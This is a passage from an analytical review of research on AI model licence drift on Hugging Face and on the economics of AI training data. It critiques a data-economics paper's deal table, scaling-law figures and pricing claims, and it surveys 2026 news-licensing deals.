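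Oderinwale, again listing McGill as her affiliation, has since worked on this problem directly in *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders* (2026). She and four co-authors, including Laufer, had language models compare the 93 licences on Hugging Face's menu. The models classified each of the 4,278 pairs by which licence was more permissive, or as equal or impossible to rank. This method orders licences by their terms, while the 2025 study ordered them by how developers had replaced them. Oderinwale and her colleagues also point out that a child model's licence can be more permissive than its parent's without violating it, and that a stricter licence can violate a copyleft one.

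They then applied the method to 9.3 million ordinary software packages. Across the five collections, a package had a more permissive licence than something it depended on in 12.3% to 57.4% of cases. In three of them, the most common case was an MIT package that relied on an Apache 2.0 one, which is usually lawful. More permissive licences downstream are therefore common in software generally, and a high rate of them is weak evidence of how often anyone breaks a licence.

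The closest later test on AI models is *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, in which Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) traced licences through the family trees of 317,133 language models. They judged 34.8% of the licence patterns incompatible, most often because a non-commercial licence was followed by one that allows commercial use. More than half of the licence fields were empty. After they used a trained classifier to fill them in, the incompatible share rose only to 36.8%. This is weak evidence that the unlabelled models are similar to the labelled ones, because the classifier learned from the labelled ones.

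In *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Among chains with a declared licence at every step, permissive terms reached the application in 95.1% of cases, but terms in every category with stronger obligations did so in fewer than 7%. The licence for StarCoder, a code-writing model, forbids certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications that used the model and declared a licence had dropped those terms. An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found that only 0.4% of code repositories kept the obligations of licences written for AI models.

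These results confirm that restrictive terms often disappear, but they don't show why. Laufer and colleagues suggested that pressures towards openness outweigh the threat of legal enforcement. The figures for applications would also look roughly like this if developers chose a permissive licence out of habit and never checked the upstream licences. Habit is more plausible in light of an earlier audit by Jewitt and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), which found that only 3.2% of the models with a permissive label included both the licence text and the copyright notice. Developers who had thought carefully about their licences would probably have included both more often.

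### What the records leave out

Laufer and colleagues could trace only the relationships that developers had recorded, and Horwitz and colleagues found that developers name a parent for fewer than 30% of models. Different sizes of the same model also count as separate families, so Alibaba's language models Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are unrelated in this dataset.

The researchers suggested that later studies use configuration files, which describe a model's internal structure. Ajibode and colleagues used these files to predict how developers had made a model when its metadata didn't specify the method. The number of adaptation chains they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and they found that fine-tuning was much more common than the tags indicated.

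Changes to Hugging Face itself can also look like changes in the models. The site began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date, which may make old models seem more alike than they are. A new field or an automatic template can change what developers report.

The study is also a single snapshot comparing parent models with their children, so it cannot show whether developers replaced licences more often in 2025 than in 2023. Newer data could help, as the site has kept growing. Stalnaker (2025) analysed 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) covered 2.56 million models by February 2026, and Oderinwale and colleagues counted 2.95 million that July. Only 637,980 of those 2.95 million had a licence, so any study of licence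 drift would still leave out most models.

The study gives every recorded inheritance equal weight, so a licence change on a model that nobody uses counts as much as one on a popular fine-tune. Most models have few users. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads made up less than half of the site's models but 97.6% of its downloads. Weighting the changes by downloads would better show how many people use models under looser terms than the original developers set.

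## The research agenda on the economics of training data

*The Economics of AI Training Data*, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas posted on 28 October 2025, examines what data costs, which neither the audit nor the Hugging Face study did. They present it as the groundwork for a field they call data economics. The paper's table of deals covers 2020 to 2025. The paper is strongest when it explains why data is hard to buy and sell, but its evidence on who gets paid is weaker than the text suggests.

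### Open Data Labs

Open Data Labs, where both authors work, has a commercial interest in data markets. CoinDesk's conference biography *Anna Kazlauskas* lists Kazlauskas as the company's co-founder and chief executive, and describes the company as the creator of Vana, a network for "user-owned data". According to MIT's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, people upload their data, AI developers pitch ideas for models to them, and those who agree to contribute get a proportional share in the model. Vana describes Open Data Labs as the team that turns this network into data services for organisations building AI. Its investors include Paradigm, Polychain and Coinbase Ventures, which took part in funding of $25 million, according to The Manila Times (2024).

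The company therefore gains if developers pay for more of the data they use and if people sell their data in groups. Kazlauskas has argued publicly for paying people for data that only they can provide. Quartz accompanied that argument with a calculation that 100 million people, each contributing exports from five platforms, would produce 450 trillion tokens, 30 times larger than any existing dataset. That is 4.5 million tokens per person, far more than most people ever write online. Much of it would probably be logs, such as listening histories and sleep records, which are useful for some models but can't replace text.

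The paper mentions that "data unions" are experimenting with collective bargaining, which is Vana's line of business, but that passage doesn't name Vana. This doesn't make the paper wrong.

### Why data is hard to trade

The argument starts from what economists call nonrivalry. Only one company can burn a given barrel of oil, but any number of developers can train on the same dataset at once. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that use can still spoil data, which they call "emergent rivalry". If test questions leak into training sets, for example, models can memorise the answers, and the test no longer measures their ability.

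The value of data also depends on what the buyer already holds. A second copy of a dataset is worth nothing to the same buyer, and a newspaper's archive is worth little to a developer who already has the same facts from other sites. The experiment by Fan and colleagues is consistent with this, since removing more than a thousand news publishers from the training data hardly changed their model's scores.

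Datasets are also hard to inspect before a sale. A buyer can't judge a dataset without looking at it, but anyone who can look at all of it can copy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the same problem for information in general in 1962. If sellers keep their data closed, buyers can't tell good data from bad and will offer only an average price. Owners of good data then have a reason to leave the market, which lowers the average further. Even a full inspection wouldn't reveal whether the seller had the right to sell the data. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, these problems are why companies negotiate most deals privately, one at a time, and why brokers matter so much.

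They are nevertheless hopeful, because other goods that once varied too much to trade easily now have standard prices. Their main examples are grain, which the Chicago Board of Trade began to standardise after 1848, and oil. But data differs from wheat in ways that weaken the comparison. An inspector could grade a wagon of wheat from a sample without giving anyone the wheat, whereas looking at data gives the viewer the data. Lots of wheat of the same grade were interchangeable, so a second bushel was worth about as much as the first, which isn't true of data. The row on oil also gets the history wrong, crediting Joseph Leiter, who is known for trying to corner the market in wheat, and including OPEC, founded in 1960, under the dates "1870s–1900s".

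Company shares, the third precedent, are a better guide. Companies differ from each other as much as datasets do, and investors rely on auditors to examine the books. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for data. A seller would put a sample into a closed test environment, where software would train a small model on it, measure the improvement and estimate the gain for a large model. The buyer would see the estimate before paying. This addresses the inspection problem more directly than grades would, though it is unclear how well results from small models carry over to other kinds of data and tasks.

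### Units and prices

AI researchers count tokens, economists discuss datasets, and privacy law deals with individual records. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas propose a common scale of five units:

- A token is the smallest piece of data that a model processes.
- A record is a single observation or labelled example.
- A dataset is a curated collection of records.
- A corpus combines several datasets.
- A stream is a continuous feed, such as new posts from a social network.

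The scale is useful as vocabulary, but not for comparing prices. The paper's example of a price per token is what AI companies charge customers for running a model, and the owners of the training text receive none of that money. Prices also don't convert from one unit to another. HarperCollins licensed books to Microsoft at $5,000 a title. For a book of 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens, that is nearly four cents a token. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens that the paper gives as the approximate limit of public internet text would cost more than half a trillion dollars.

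The authors announce five pricing mechanisms but describe six, because they call implicit exchange the fifth after already listing five others.

| Mechanism | What the buyer pays for | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Per-unit pricing | Each book, track, image or minute of video | HarperCollins and Microsoft, $5,000 per book, half of it for the author |
| Aggregate licensing | Access to a collection for a limited time | News Corp and OpenAI, over $250 million for five years |
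| Service-based pricing | Labelling, cleaning or checking existing data | Scale AI, with no price for a particular job |
| Commissioning | New data made to order | Mercor, with annualised revenue of about $450 million but no price for a particular job |
| Open commons | Nothing | Common Crawl and the Protein Data Bank |
| Implicit exchange | Data that users give in return for a free service | Reddit, which licensed its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year |

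### Who gets paid

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that 7 of the 24 deals in their table compensate the original creators and that the other 17 reward only intermediaries. The second number doesn't match the table, where the compensation column has 8 rows with "yes", 9 with "no", 3 with "unclear", 1 with "partial", 1 with "variable" and 2 with "not applicable". They presumably left Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers over unauthorised use of books out of the 7, but that would put a payment of about $3,000 per book among the deals that reward only intermediaries.

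Several rows in the table aren't data deals. Besides the settlement, they include a $14.3 billion purchase of 49% of Scale AI, Salesforce's takeover of the software company Informatica for about $8 billion, and the free datasets of LAION and Common Crawl. Without these four, 20 rows remain, of which 7 pay creators, 9 do not, and 4 are unclear or partial. Nine out of 20 is a lot, but it doesn't support the abstract's statement that "most deals" exclude creators. The nine also differ from one another. News Corp's journalists earn salaries for their articles, while Reddit's users wrote without pay. Planet Labs takes the satellite images it sells, so it is hard to identify an unpaid creator.

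Jia and colleagues studied a larger sample of 73 public deals and found a bleaker result. Only six deals mention sharing revenue with the people who produced the data. They compare $677.3 million in disclosed payments with creator royalties that "round to almost zero". The low number of revenue-sharing deals is informative, but the comparison of payments is not, because only one of the six deals has a public figure for the creators' share, $2,500. That equals an author's half of the HarperCollins fee for one book. If the figure comes from that deal, Jia and colleagues have compared the payment for a single title with the disclosed value of the whole market.

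Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call their picture of the market "incomplete but representative", but they can't know that it is representative, since most deals are private. Jia and colleagues are more careful, warning that their list probably leans towards large, English-language and American agreements. Together, the two samples show that public terms rarely promise creators a share, and it is still unknown how much money reaches them.

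### Data as an input to production

Economists describe production with a function that relates output to inputs. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas propose this one for AI:

Y = f(K, L, D, A)

Y is output, K is capital (including computers), L is labour, D is data and A is technology, including better algorithms. The authors treat data as a separate input because they think it doesn't fit under capital, labour or technology. Data doesn't wear out with use the way a machine does, though it can go stale. Unlike an hour of work, it can serve many producers at once. It also differs from a general improvement in technology because it has to be acquired, often at great cost, and one batch can be worth far more than another.

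Nonrivalry is the best reason for a separate D. Suppose a company opens a second office with as many computers and staff as the first, and uses the same data in both. Output doubles, although the company has bought no new data. If it also doubles its data and this helps at all, output more than doubles. A model that counted data as ordinary capital would miss this. However, the example works only if Y means services sold. If Y means the quality of the best model, a second copy of the same model adds nothing. The paper defines Y only as "output" and explicitly doesn't propose a form for f, so the equation makes no predictions yet.

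Research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows, comes closest to putting a number on D. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the exponents "typically between 0.3 and 0.5", citing two papers, but neither paper's exponent for data is in that range. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reports about 0.095, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) estimates about 0.28. The 0.5 may come from the second paper's separate finding that the best amount of data grows roughly with the square root of computing power.

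The difference matters for pricing data. Doubling the data cuts the part of the error that depends on data by about 6% with an exponent of 0.095, about 18% with 0.28, and 29% with 0.5. All of these exponents imply diminishing returns, so the paper's broader point is still correct. The paper also warns that nobody knows whether the pattern holds beyond the limits of public text, or how lower error translates into revenue.

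The paper ends with four open problems. The first is how to measure the value of data when it depends on the buyer, the other data in the mix and who else has access. The second is which property rights would let people pool data without losing privacy or creating monopolies. The third is how much data contributes to production. Companies don't publish what they train on and what they earn from it, so the authors suggest running controlled experiments and studying cases where access to data changed for outside reasons. The fourth is how to design markets for goods whose value depends on how buyers combine them. The third problem looks the most tractable, because researchers can already train two models that differ only in their data, as Fan and colleagues did.

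### Open commons and collective bargaining

The second problem involves a choice about who should control data. If an additional user costs nobody anything, any price above zero turns away someone who could have benefited. This is the economic case for an open commons, with public money or volunteers covering the cost of making the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that free datasets hold down the prices of commercial ones. Developers can already train on fully open collections such as Common Corpus and Common Pile. But according to the Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, open-source AI also relies on web crawls, which may not be feasible or legal to open completely. The 2024 audit found that websites were closing off parts of that supply. A commons also does little for newspapers, which have to pay reporters before there is anything to share.

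Collective bargaining can give people who sell data more power than they have alone. Each person's posts are easy to replace, so a developer can ignore one person who asks for money, but it can't so easily ignore a million people who withhold their data together. The best example in the paper is *Le Monde*, where journalists used their union's leverage to obtain 25% of the revenue from AI deals. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*, that more than 40 news publishers, including the *New York Times* and *The Economist*, had joined SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. The Anthropic settlement was arguably collective bargaining too, since the authors sued as a class. It is by far the largest payment to creators in the table.

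All these groups controlled something that buyers couldn't easily replace or had already used without permission. Ordinary users mostly don't, and early results for them are modest. In September 2025, Axios' *New wallet app lets users store their own training data* described the rewards from Vana's new app as "still low". Jia and colleagues accept that prices may collapse for data that many people can supply. They propose forming a temporary union for each task, made up of the people whose combined data is most useful for it.

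Such a union would have to divide its income, and Jia and colleagues suggest using Shapley values, which average what each member adds over every order in which members could join. Suppose dataset A alone raises a model's score by 4 points, B alone by 2, and both together by 5. A adds 4 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 3.5. B adds 2 or 1, so its share is 1.5, and the shares add up to 5. The method is fair in that each share reflects what the member adds, but calculating it exactly requires the score for every possible combination of members. With 30 members there are over a billion combinations, and a union of internet users might have millions of members, so researchers would have to approximate the shares. Jia and colleagues have not built or piloted their system.

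For now, bargaining looks most promising for professional work that is hard to replace, while a commons looks most promising for data the public has already paid to produce. The OECD also favours a mix of commercial and non-commercial agreements.

### Deals in 2026

The largest priced deal in the 2026 news coverage undermines one of the paper's claims. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's agreement with OpenAI as exclusive and write that exclusivity commands a premium. In March 2026 News Corp licensed its American and British content to Meta for three years, for both training and answers to users, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*. Meta agreed to pay up to $50 million a year, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Engadget's *Meta signs a multimillion dollar AI licensing deal with News Corp*. OpenAI's $250 million over five years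 also averages $50 million a year. The OpenAI deal was therefore either not exclusive or exclusive only in some narrow sense, and no premium is visible. The two deals are a good example of nonrivalry, though, because News Corp sold much the same material twice for about the same annual price.

Other deals followed in November. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, reported an agreement with the Associated Press, and Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported a multiyear one. A month earlier, Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, had written that big agreements seemed to be slowing down, and two more deals don't settle whether they are. Small publishers may see little of the money whether or not deals are slowing. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (2026), Pachal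 writes that reselling scraped content is an estimated $1 billion business and that very little of that money reaches newsrooms.

Publishers are also changing what they sell. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, finds that training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Buyers are starting to pay when an article contributes to an answer. Jaźwińska reported in the *Columbia Journalism Review* that Reddit's executives have floated a price that rises as its posts become more important to AI answers. In the paper's terms, publishers are moving from selling a corpus to selling a stream. Payment for answers avoids part of the attribution problem, because a system can log which articles it retrieved. It doesn't help with text a model has already learned from, because no such log shows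 how much each article contributed.
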